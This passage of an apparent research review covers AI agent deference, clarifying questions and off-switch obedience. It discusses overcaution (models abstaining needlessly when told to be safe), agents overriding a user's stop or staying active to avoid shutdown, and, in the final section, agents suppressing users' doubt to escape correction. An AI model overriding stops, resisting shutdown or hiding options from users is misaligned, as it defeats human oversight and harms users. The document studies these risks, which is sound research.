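Response competition is a concern here too, because a model unsure of its answer gives no answer letter a high probability, so the letter for "delegate" may be the most probable simply because the others are low. Ackerman ran a version in which some of the models first decided only whether to answer, then saw the question again if they chose to answer. The link with entropy weakened but generally remained.

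Other factors kept the models from using their uncertainty well. Some were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had answered every question correctly, and OpenAI's models were almost always too ready to answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team outscored its stronger member working alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Even a real link between uncertainty and deference can therefore be too weak to help much.

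### Raising and lowering a model's confidence

A correlation can't show that uncertainty causes a model to hold back, however many surface signs the researcher removes. Kumaran and colleagues addressed this by changing a model's internal confidence directly. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 four-choice factual questions.

In Phase 1, the models had to choose an answer. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer, which they adjusted using another 1,000 questions to better match how often the model was right.

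Phase 2 repeated the questions and added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose to 69.1%. A 0.1 increase in its Phase 1 confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

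Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether properties of the questions explained the model's abstentions better than its confidence did. They measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. They also measured how well retrieved documents matched the question, and summarized the question's meaning and structure in ten numbers. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these measures, but it explained only part of the abstentions, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit, where zero means no explanatory power) of about 0.11.

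Kumaran and colleagues' result seems to contradict Ackerman's finding that surface signs often mattered as much as uncertainty, but the two studies used different controls. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for how difficult the questions were for GPT-4o, while Ackerman also controlled for the model's guess about how difficult people would find them. A model may be responding to an impression of difficulty that its own success rate doesn't capture.

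The prompt also made a large difference. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions when told to be safe, whereas OpenAI's models tended to answer too often in the delegate game. How often they hold back evidently depends on how the task presents the choice, as well as on how sure they are.

In Phase 3, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google whose internal activity they could change. They picked 50 questions it had answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. They used the average difference in internal activity between the two groups as a steering vector, which they could add to the model's activity while it read a new question. Adding the vector was meant to raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it was meant to lower it.

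On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. At the strongest settings, averaged over the network's middle layers, it abstained 66.5% of the time when the researchers lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with lowered confidence and 53.7% with raised confidence. About half of the extra answers it gave with raised confidence were therefore right, so with lowered confidence it was declining many questions it could have answered correctly.

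The steering clearly caused the change in abstention, but it may have changed more than confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from trials in which the model could already abstain, and sorted those trials partly by how inclined it was to do so. The vector may therefore contain a general tendency to choose the fifth option. The researchers chose these trials to capture the form of confidence that the model uses when deciding whether to answer.

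Their mediation analysis attributed 67% of the steering effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into abstention. The confidence share was 71% when they also accounted for question difficulty. But they measured the shift in confidence as the change in the top answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Because the model always chose the most probable option, this is close to measuring whether it abstained. The 67% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model abstained because it became less sure of the answer.

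Phase 2 avoids this problem by measuring confidence before the model could abstain, but it has a different problem, response competition. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, a fifth option needs only slightly more than a fifth of the probability to win. An assistant that worked this way might ask which folder to use when there are ten possibilities but not when there are two, since each of the two could still get almost half of the probability.

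The strongest evidence against pure competition is that stated confidence helps predict abstention independently of the answer probabilities. The researchers measured stated confidence separately, by showing each model its answer and asking how likely it was to be correct. Stated confidence and the answer probabilities correlated only moderately, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Small probes of Gemma's activity just before it answered could predict both.

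Phase 4 varied the rule for answering instead of the models' confidence. The models were told to rate their confidence silently and answer only if it was above a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Otherwise, they were to choose an option that meant asking a better-informed model for advice. GPT-4o held back more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence still predicted its choices. But it was very cautious: when it was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or hold back at a threshold of about 46%, whereas a model following the instruction exactly would have switched at 80%.

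The researchers also tested DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B, and found the same general pattern in all four models. They excluded a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in Phase 2. That was sensible, since there were almost no decisions to abstain for the study to explain, but it means the findings apply to models that hold back at a reasonable rate. A model that almost never holds back is the kind that might delete a folder while in doubt, and the study doesn't show whether Llama lacked the uncertainty or failed to act on it.

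### An agent that asked for help too late

Some designers build in the link between uncertainty and deference by making an agent ask for help whenever a chosen measure of its uncertainty is high. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this with the CoinRun agent described earlier, which learns to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of going to the coin. They trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move.

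Each of five triggers made the agent ask for help based on the probabilities it gave to its possible moves. One made it ask when the probability of its most likely move was low, and another when the entropy over all its moves was high. In tests over 1,000 levels, the agent got the coin more often with every trigger than without help, even when it rarely asked.

Recordings of the runs showed that the agent mostly got help late. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, a position it had never seen in training. It asked repeatedly after running past the coin and reaching the wall at the far right, where the coin used to be. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five triggers, probably because it brought in the mentor earlier.

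The triggers measured the agent's uncertainty about its next move. The agent had little such uncertainty near a misplaced coin because it had learned to go right. It was mistaken about the goal but not uncertain about it, so the triggers could not detect the mistake. Similarly, an agent asked to delete a folder could be certain how to delete the one it has found without realizing that the user meant another. If its designer made it ask whenever it was unsure which command to run, it would ask about file permissions but delete the wrong folder without asking.

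Trinh and colleagues then tested whether better signals were available. A detector of unusual situations based on the agent's internal activity did better than the five triggers, but only about as well as random asking, and its requests were unrelated to the coin's location. Next they trained separate policies on the test levels to decide when to ask, which isn't possible in real use but shows what could be achieved. A policy given the game screen asked in 11.4% of moments when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. One given only the agent's internal activity asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges.

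The researchers suggest that the agent's internal activity didn't represent the coin, so no trigger based on that activity could have responded to the coin. The evidence comes from one small agent in one game, and large language models represent far more of what they read. For any assistant, it would still be useful to compare a trigger with asking at random at the same rate. A trigger may get better results than never asking because the help itself is useful, and only this comparison shows whether the trigger picks good moments.

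### Uncertainty about the request and about the action

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates an agent's uncertainty about its action from its uncertainty about the request. An agent shopping online may report low confidence because many products are similar, in which case it should proceed carefully, or because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size, in which case it should ask. A single confidence score can't distinguish these cases, so Matsnev prompts the agent to give two numbers at each step, one for how sure it is that its action will help and one for how incomplete the request is. When the second number reaches 0.5, the agent must ask the user.

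He tested the method on online shopping tasks and simulated household tasks, and made half of them vague by removing details. If the agent asked about a vague task, it received the full instruction. The table shows the results for the five models. If an agent asked at random, about half of its questions would be needed.

| Model | Vague shopping tasks where it asked | Shopping questions that were needed | Vague household tasks where it asked | Household questions that were needed |
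|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10.5% | 26.7% | 48.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70.0% | 54.7% | 92.9% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.5% | 24.5% | 72.9% | 71.4% |

Matsnev compared the two-number method with two alternatives that prompt for a single confidence score and let the agent ask for clarification. One of them also keeps earlier confidence scores in the agent's memory. He scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of vague tasks where the agent asked with the share of its questions that were needed. On average, the two-number method scored about 0.28 higher than the simpler alternative and 0.21 higher than the one with memory.

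On the shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7 was clearly better than asking at random. GPT-5.1 asked few questions there, mostly about requests that were already complete, but nearly all of its questions on the household tasks were needed. This may be because the household tasks had an obvious element removed, as in "put a mug somewhere", while a shopping request without a colour still sounds complete. That would fit the earlier evidence that models notice visible gaps more readily than hidden ones. Models' reports of how incomplete a request is may therefore depend partly on how incomplete it looks, but Matsnev didn't test this or vary how hesitant the user sounded.

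The method also can't show that uncertainty makes agents ask on their own, because the prompt tells them to ask when the number is high. Having to report the extra numbers may distract them. Average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the new one, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

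He also tested the other number, confidence in the action. With GPT-5.1 on the original household tasks, a score based on multiplying the confidence reported at each step predicted very well which runs would fail. When he replaced the reported confidences with random numbers, the score predicted failure about as well. Failed runs were longer, so the score mostly measured run length rather than uncertainty.

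### What carries over to goals

Ackerman and Kumaran and colleagues studied uncertainty about facts, where the right answer doesn't depend on the person asking. Trinh and colleagues' triggers measured uncertainty about moves. An agent helping a user may know every relevant fact about both folders and still not know which one the user means.

There is some reason to expect that a model that acts on one kind of uncertainty will also act on the other. Ackerman found no significant difference between questions of fact and questions of reasoning, so the link isn't confined to recalling facts. However, Subias and colleagues describe evidence that monkeys' judgements of their own performance were more consistent within memory tests or within perception tests than between the two, which may mean that self-assessment is partly specific to the kind of task.

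Kumaran and colleagues' experiment also gave the models a list of possible answers. Their probes found almost no sign of the later confidence signal when the model had read the question but not the options. An assistant with an unclear request usually has to find the possible goals itself. A model could therefore abstain sensibly on listed answers and still fail to ask which folder the user means, because it hasn't looked for a second folder that fits the request.

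The methods carry over more easily than the results. An experimenter could build a steering vector from the model's activations on clear and ambiguous folder requests, recorded before the model has any option to ask. Half of the users in each group should sound hesitant, since otherwise the vector could encode the user's tone along with the ambiguity. The experimenter could then use the vector to lower the model's uncertainty about an ambiguous request without changing the request's wording. If uncertainty causes the model to ask questions, it should ask less often, whether the user sounds confident or hesitant.

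The reverse test would add a vector built only from the difference between hesitant and confident wording, on requests where a written ticket already names the folder. If the model then asked more often while its belief about the folder stayed the same, that would be direct evidence of cue-driven deference. Both tests need access to the model's internal activity, so outside researchers could run them only on open models. They would also have to confirm separately that each vector changed what it was meant to change.

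## Training methods and fixed rules that change what triggers deference

If tests showed that a user's tone was making an assistant ask questions, its designers could change the training data, have the assistant plan with an explicit belief about the goal, or change the penalties for mistakes and questions. They could also make the assistant obey stop signals regardless of what it believes. Some of these changes weaken the influence of cues, while others mostly change how often the assistant asks.

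### Breaking the link in the training data

The most direct remedy is to vary cues and ambiguity independently in training. For the folder agent, a designer would list the cues to cover, such as "um", hedges and pauses. In each training episode, a program would randomly decide, with even odds, whether two folders fit the request and, independently, whether the user hesitates. The reward would stay the same. In the invented example, the cue-driven agent would then earn 2.5 points less per episode than the uncertainty-driven one, instead of 0.10 less, so training would push the agent away from relying on the cue much more strongly.

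Full independence may not be necessary, as the maze experiments described earlier suggest, and the most useful additions are confident users with ambiguous requests.

If a coin toss decides when simulated users hesitate, hesitation carries no information and the agent learns to ignore it, although a real pause can be evidence. In the earlier case where a pause lowered the agent's belief from 0.99 to 0.943, an agent that ignored the pause would delete the folder when it should ask. A designer can avoid this by making the pause depend on which folder the user means, but not on how many folders fit the request. For example, simulated users could pause more often over the early version, which is harder to describe, even when a written ticket has already named it. The agent could then learn that a pause is evidence and that a ticket outweighs it.

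The method covers only the cues the designer thought of. Suppose the program randomizes "um", but the language model that writes the requests makes the ambiguous ones shorter. If length matches ambiguity in 98% of episodes, an agent that asks after short messages gives up the same 0.10 per episode as the one that relied on "um". Spelling, punctuation and typing speed could also be such cues.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) study clarifying questions about software bug reports. They had GPT-5 delete selected kinds of information from 500 reports. To remove one such giveaway, they told it to write as a real developer would and never mention that something was missing. But it could describe the error vaguely where deleting it would sound unnatural, so some incomplete reports probably still look vague. The researchers checked 50 rewrites by hand for missing content and plausibility,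 which might not reveal a small difference in style.

The training method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues favours situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, so nobody has to name the cue. For an agent that relies on "um", those would be ambiguous requests from confident users, and for one that relies on message length, they would be long ambiguous messages. But the method can choose only among situations the training program can produce. If every simulated user with an ambiguous request hesitates, the method has no ambiguous requests from confident users to select.

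Varying a cue independently can therefore stop an agent from relying on it, but the agent may then rely on a different cue.

### Planning with an explicit belief

Another remedy is to have the agent plan its actions using a probability for each possible goal. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in their Minecraft game, which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. A builder wants a particular house in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and the assistant can't see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

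Their method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by searching through a tree of possible future moves. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant can't do the same, because what happens next depends on the builder and the reward depends on a house it can't see. AssistanceZero fills both gaps with predictions from a neural network, which takes in the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

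- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the reward still to come.
- The reward head predicts the goal, as a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the builder will do next.

The search tries out sequences of actions, using the reward head to estimate the reward for each action and the human-action head to estimate how the builder would respond. After each batch of episodes, training moves the policy head toward the actions the search chose, the value head toward the rewards that followed, the reward head toward the real house, and the human-action head toward the builder's real actions.

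Working with a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The best assistant trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method built 7%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the approach with people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with an assistant trained by imitation, with AssistanceZero's assistant and with an expert human, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

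The assistant could not ask questions in the game. When unsure, it could only wait or do work that required little knowledge of the plan, such as digging the foundation. The experiment shows that an agent can help without fully knowing the goal, but it doesn't test when such an agent would ask questions.

#### How the simulated builder could bring cues back

The reward head learns what a builder's behaviour means from a simulated builder, so a false link between behaviour and meaning in the simulation can carry over into the assistant's belief. Laidlaw and colleagues based their simulated builders partly on recordings of five people over 18 episodes. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that only imitated people predicted them well but completed only 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. They chose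 a combination of imitation and tree search, which reached 75%.

The people in the recordings saw the target house as a transparent blueprint, so they had little reason to hesitate about the goal. If they paused, it was probably to plan a step or find the right control. A model that imitates them could copy those pauses, and the reward head could learn any link that happened to exist between the pauses and parts of the house in a small set of recordings. The link would be much stronger if a designer added pauses by hand whenever many target houses were still possible, as described earlier.

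An agent can plan perfectly and still be cue-driven if its belief depends on the cue. Suppose the reward head in the folder example has learned to use only the first matching folder and the user's tone. In the invented training data, the first folder is correct 99% of the time when the user sounds sure and 51% of the time when the user hesitates, so the head would learn those probabilities. A planner using them would delete the first folder when the user sounds sure, since 99% is above the 97.5% threshold, and would ask when the user hesitates.

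Training the head to predict the goal discourages this shortcut, because a head that used it would have an average prediction loss about 8% higher than one that checked for a second folder. Whether that difference is enough to prevent the shortcut depends on how hard the second folder is to find.

A test that measured the agent's uncertainty would classify this agent's deference as uncertainty-driven, because the agent would ask questions when it was unsure. The fault would show if the agent still became unsure whenever the user said "um", even after a written ticket had settled the goal.

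When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the policy head choose alone, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. Removing the search saves computation, but the remaining network turns a history into actions, and its policy head need not use the reward head's prediction. A designer who wants the explicit belief to control when the agent asks has to keep the search running or test the policy head separately.

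Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the approach to language models by having one model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. They expect this to give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions. The model playing the user might or might not word unclear requests hesitantly, so the designer would still need to vary the cues deliberately.

Making a belief explicit therefore doesn't by itself stop an assistant from relying on cues, but it lets the designer read the belief directly and check whether an uninformative pause changes it.

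### Penalties for mistakes and questions

A designer could instead penalize wrong actions more heavily, but this mostly changes how often an agent asks. The table shows the average reward per episode for wrong-deletion penalties of 30 and 300. It uses the invented training data, in which hesitation and ambiguity coincide in 98% of episodes.

| Agent | Wrong deletion loses 30 | Wrong deletion loses 300 |
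|---|---|---|
| Asks whenever two folders fit | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Asks hesitant users, otherwise leaves two matching folders alone | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Asks hesitant users, otherwise deletes the first match | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Asks everyone | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The larger penalty discourages the careless agent from deleting the first match. But that agent could improve its score without learning to ask when a request is ambiguous, either by asking everyone or by leaving the folders alone for confident users. The penalty doesn't affect the cautious cue-driven agent, which never deletes the wrong folder.

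#### Learning to defer in PACT

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated household robot to decide whether to ask before it helps. The robot works with simulated people over several days of 12 hourly steps each. At each step it guesses what the person intends and then which tasks would help, and it can ask a question at either point.

One version of the robot uses a learning-to-defer loss, which treats asking as handing the decision to the person:

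loss = c_err × e × P(go ahead) + c_ask × P(ask)

Here e is 1 if going ahead without a question would lead to a mistake and 0 if it wouldn't, c_err is the penalty for a mistake, and c_ask is the penalty for a question. Training makes a question less likely when e is 0, because only asking adds to the loss, and more likely when e is 1 and c_err is larger than c_ask. If mistakes happen with probability p in situations that look the same to the robot, it minimizes its average loss by asking whenever p exceeds c_ask/c_err. In the folder example, c_ask is 1 and c_err is 40, the difference between a right and a wrong deletion, so the threshold is again 1/40.

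PACT compares this ratio with a different quantity, P(ask), which is the trained robot's learned tendency to ask. The robot asks when P(ask) is above c_ask/c_err. Training has already taken the two penalties into account, so using the ratio counts them a second time. With a ratio of 1/40, or 2.5%, even a robot that puts 95% on going ahead and 5% on asking would ask. This makes the robot ask more often without changing what prompts its questions.

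The loss refers only to mistakes, not uncertainty, so the robot can learn to ask after anything that predicts a mistake. Its inputs include the person's profile, personality traits and history. If it misjudged people with a certain personality more often in training, it could learn to question them more, even when their current need is obvious. A hesitation cue could have the same effect if the robot could see it.

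The main version of PACT uses reinforcement learning with four rewards. Going ahead correctly earns 1, a necessary question earns 1 − c_ask, a needless question loses c_ask, and going ahead wrongly loses 1. If p is the chance that going ahead would be a mistake, asking has an expected reward of p − c_ask and going ahead has one of 1 − 2p, so the robot should ask only when p is above (1 + c_ask)/3. Even if c_ask were zero, it would go ahead with a 30% chance of being wrong. That may be sensible when the robot is fetching a cup, but the same reward would apply if a mistake did permanent damage.

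He and colleagues report that both trained versions did their tasks accurately while asking fewer questions than some of the prompted versions. The trained robots often asked a lot at first and then less as they learned about the person. An uncertainty-driven robot would behave this way, but so would one that asked whenever its record of past interactions was short. The study's ask rate combines all steps, so it doesn't show how often the robot interrupted people whose needs were clear. The simulated people also answered from their true goals, so the robot couldn't learn that an unsure person may answer wrongly.

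#### Rewarding useful questions in CLARITI

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to read an incomplete bug report and write questions. A separate agent then tries to fix the bug using the answers. CLARITI is rewarded for the questions themselves, and the reward has four equally weighted parts. Questions score well if the report doesn't already answer them, if they differ from each other and from the questions asked about other reports, if the user could answer them (meaning the answer appears in the original, complete report), and if they concern the kinds of information that matter most for fixing bugs.

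The parts are checked in order, and a set of questions that fails one check earns nothing from the later ones. This prevents the model from exploiting the check for answerable questions by asking for details the user has already given.

On 250 incomplete bug reports, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs when no questions were asked, 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8% when CLARITI asked an average of 3.0. The last two results differ by only three bugs, so CLARITI's main advantage was that it needed fewer questions. When the researchers removed the check that users could answer the questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions.

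The reward in this scheme doesn't depend on the user's tone, because it compares the questions with what is missing from the report. But the researchers tested CLARITI only on incomplete reports. The agent fixed 41.6% of the bugs when it had the complete reports, but that figure is a ceiling for comparison and doesn't measure needless questions. CLARITI's training reports were incomplete too. Any question about a complete report would fail one of the checks, but the model had no such reports to learn from. It did ask no questions about one test report, while GPT-5 and a smaller model asked only useless ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this was probably a by-product of the reward rather than a learned policy.

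#### Comparing asking with going ahead in CLEAT

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train an agent on how much asking a question changes the result. They pause a simulated conversation and continue it in two ways with the same hidden goal. In the first continuation, the agent asks a particular question. In the second, it proceeds as it normally would, which may include asking something later. The question's residual value is the average result of the first continuation minus the average result of the second.

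A small second model, the controller, learns to predict this value from the conversation, and the agent learns from the same results. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is above zero. A question's value can change as the agent improves. For example, a folder agent that learns to find written tickets will need fewer answers from the user. When the researchers stopped updating the controller partway through training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

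CLEAT had a higher average score than every comparison method in all ten settings. On a travel-planning benchmark it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. On IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and complete requests, it correctly chose whether to ask or go ahead 84.0% of the time, versus 77.5% for the next best method and 65.7% for the same model without training.

The IN3 score is the most relevant of these results to fully specified requests, but it combines errors from asking too often with errors from asking too seldom, so it doesn't measure how many complete requests prompted a needless question. Huang and colleagues used simulated users throughout and acknowledge that live conversations rarely allow repeated continuations from the same point.

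Comparing the two continuations prevents a cue from being wrongly credited in a particular case. If a hesitant user's request is clear, the comparison shows that the question didn't help. But the controller still has to predict the value of asking in new conversations, and it can use the cue for that. In the invented folder data, asking is worth 9 more than not asking when two folders fit and 1 less when only one does. A controller using only the user's hesitation would predict 8.8 for hesitant users and −0.8 for others, which would account for about 92% of the variation. CLEAT therefore provides a better training signal, but it needs varied cues to stop the controller from using hesitation as a shortcut.

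### Obeying a stop whatever the agent believes

The approaches so far try to make the agent ask at better times. A fixed rule could instead require the agent to obey an explicit stop or correction, whatever it believes about the goal.

The argument for the rule begins with a weakness in uncertainty-driven yielding. In the off-switch calculation, the agent gains less from waiting as it becomes surer. With the folder payoffs, yielding to a perfect judge beats deleting at once by 3 points when the agent is 90% sure, but by only 0.003 points when it is 99.99% sure. The smaller gain is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified, but the agent may have reached 99.99% by misreading a ticket.

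Suppose this agent announces the deletion and the user says no. If the agent expects users to be right 99% of the time, the objection lowers its belief only to about 99%. Deleting the folder still has an expected value of 9.6, so the agent would override the user's objection unless a fixed rule stopped it.

Lazarski and Fisac show that a person may be able to do little to correct a robot's wrong belief. In their block-building example, the robot starts out assigning a probability of more than two thirds to the wrong shape, and it assumes that the person is only building, not trying to inform it. The person can usefully put a block on the side or on top, but either way the robot adds the other block and completes the wrong shape. Having the robot assume that the person is more rational doesn't help, because the move that fits the right shape also fits the wrong one.

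Their remedy is for the robot to treat a person's move as chosen partly to inform it. In games where this gives each goal a distinguishing move, the person can obtain either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts about this approach, since the person may not intend to signal anything. They reply that such a robot is more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. That responsiveness could be a drawback when a person hesitates, because a robot that looks for deliberate signals might treat an "um" as one.

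Repeated interaction is another reason for a fixed rule. An agent that treats "stop" only as evidence may conclude that its last plan was bad and stay active to propose another, since shutting down would end its chances to help. It may do this even when the person wants it to shut down. Separate signals for "wait" and "shut down" make it easier to tell which the person wants.

#### The case against the rule

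A person who says "stop" can be mistaken. In the folder example, a mistaken stop forgoes the 10 points a good deletion would have earned, while approving a bad deletion loses 30. A rule that covers only stops therefore guards against the larger loss by risking the smaller one. A rule to obey every instruction would be much riskier, because the agent would delete the wrong folder if someone firmly told it to.

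Stopping isn't always harmless, though. If the agent is halfway through moving a database, an immediate halt could leave both copies unusable, and the user may not know that. The objection is more general in the partially observable off-switch games of Garber and colleagues, where even a rational person should not always have the final say when the agent has information the person lacks. A designer could have the agent finish the shortest sequence of steps that leaves everything recoverable, but then the agent would judge how much to do after being told to stop.

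The other objection is that the rule does nothing unless somebody gives a signal. A confident user who has forgotten about the second folder has no reason to say "stop". The rule would help that user only if the agent announced a plan that named both folders and then waited, and the agent needs some other reason to do that.

An agent also learns nothing from obedience alone. AssistanceZero's assistant removed all the extra blocks after the player broke one, whereas an agent that only obeyed might leave that block alone and keep the rest. A designer can have the agent obey the correction at once and also use it to update its belief.

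#### Commands and cues

The rule depends on separating a command, which expresses a decision, from a hesitation cue, which is at most evidence. The table gives some examples for the folder agent.

| What the user does | What it is | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Presses a stop button or says "stop" | Command | Stop, whatever it believes |
| Says "not that one" | Correction | Leave that folder alone and update its belief |
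| Says "hold on a second" | Command to wait | Wait until the user continues |
| Says "um, delete the old project folder" | Cue | Treat the "um" as evidence only if it bears on the goal |
| Pauses before approving the plan | Cue | Consider whether the user may be mistaken |

"Hold on a second" sounds hesitant, but it is an instruction and the agent should follow it. If a trained classifier decides what counts as a command, it could learn to treat any hesitant phrase as a stop command. The fixed rule would then produce cue-driven deference through the classifier. A stop button or a short list of stop words avoids this problem, as long as users know about them.

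Under the rule, the agent obeys an explicit stop signal regardless of its own belief or the user's tone. The rule doesn't change when the agent asks questions, so an assistant could obey every such signal and still question only hesitant users.

### An incentive to keep doubt from showing

An agent that defers only when people show doubt could gain by keeping them from showing it. It might mention just one of the two folders in a confident summary, or ask for approval so quickly that the user has no time to reconsider.

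With a correct reward, the agent usually loses value by hiding the second folder, because a question is worth 9 when the request is ambiguous. But if training uses the user's rating at the end of the session, and the user won't notice a wrong deletion for weeks, deleting without asking seems to earn 10 and asking seems to earn 9. The agent then gains 1 whenever it prevents the doubt that would have led to a question. An agent with a simple habit of asking after "um" wouldn't plan to do this, but training could still reinforce a style of message that makes users hesitate less.

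*The Veto Variable* argues more generally that an agent that regards its goal as settled expects to achieve more, whatever the goal is, if people become less likely to override it. The agent doesn't have to harm anyone or disable the off switch, because people could simply stop using it. The argument assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected, and the paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such agents are. An agent that is uncertain about its goal has the opposite incentive if its uncertainty is well calibrated and people judge well.

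The strongest argument for uncertainty over fixed obedience is that an agent that must obey every stop, but is sure it knows better, has a reason to prevent people from saying "stop". An uncertain agent has a reason to want their objections, because they are informative. However, a fixed rule still works when the agent is wrong and no longer uncertain. A designer can use both, with uncertainty to make the agent seek correction and a rule to make it accept correction when it sees no need.

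Laidlaw and colleagues describe a related incentive in their own experiments. To make learning easier, they tried rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it placed or removed itself. They warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the human from building so that it could do the work instead. The warning concerns people's actions rather than their doubts, but the cause is similar because the assistant no longer shares the person's reward.

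Neither argument establishes that a trained assistant has suppressed users' doubt to avoid deferring. Experiments have shown that an assistant's messages can suppress doubt without that aim. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study, people who couldn't see the board accepted more wrong placements when the Worker's messages didn't describe the piece, although the researchers hadn't trained the Worker to hide anything.

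An experimenter could test for the incentive by letting the folder agent choose between a message that names one folder and one that names both. Simulated users would hesitate more often after the second message, and each time they hesitated, the agent would have to ask a question and take a penalty. If agents trained on end-of-session ratings came to prefer the first message and agents trained on the correct reward did not, that would be direct evidence that training on ratings had taught the first group to keep users from showing doubt.
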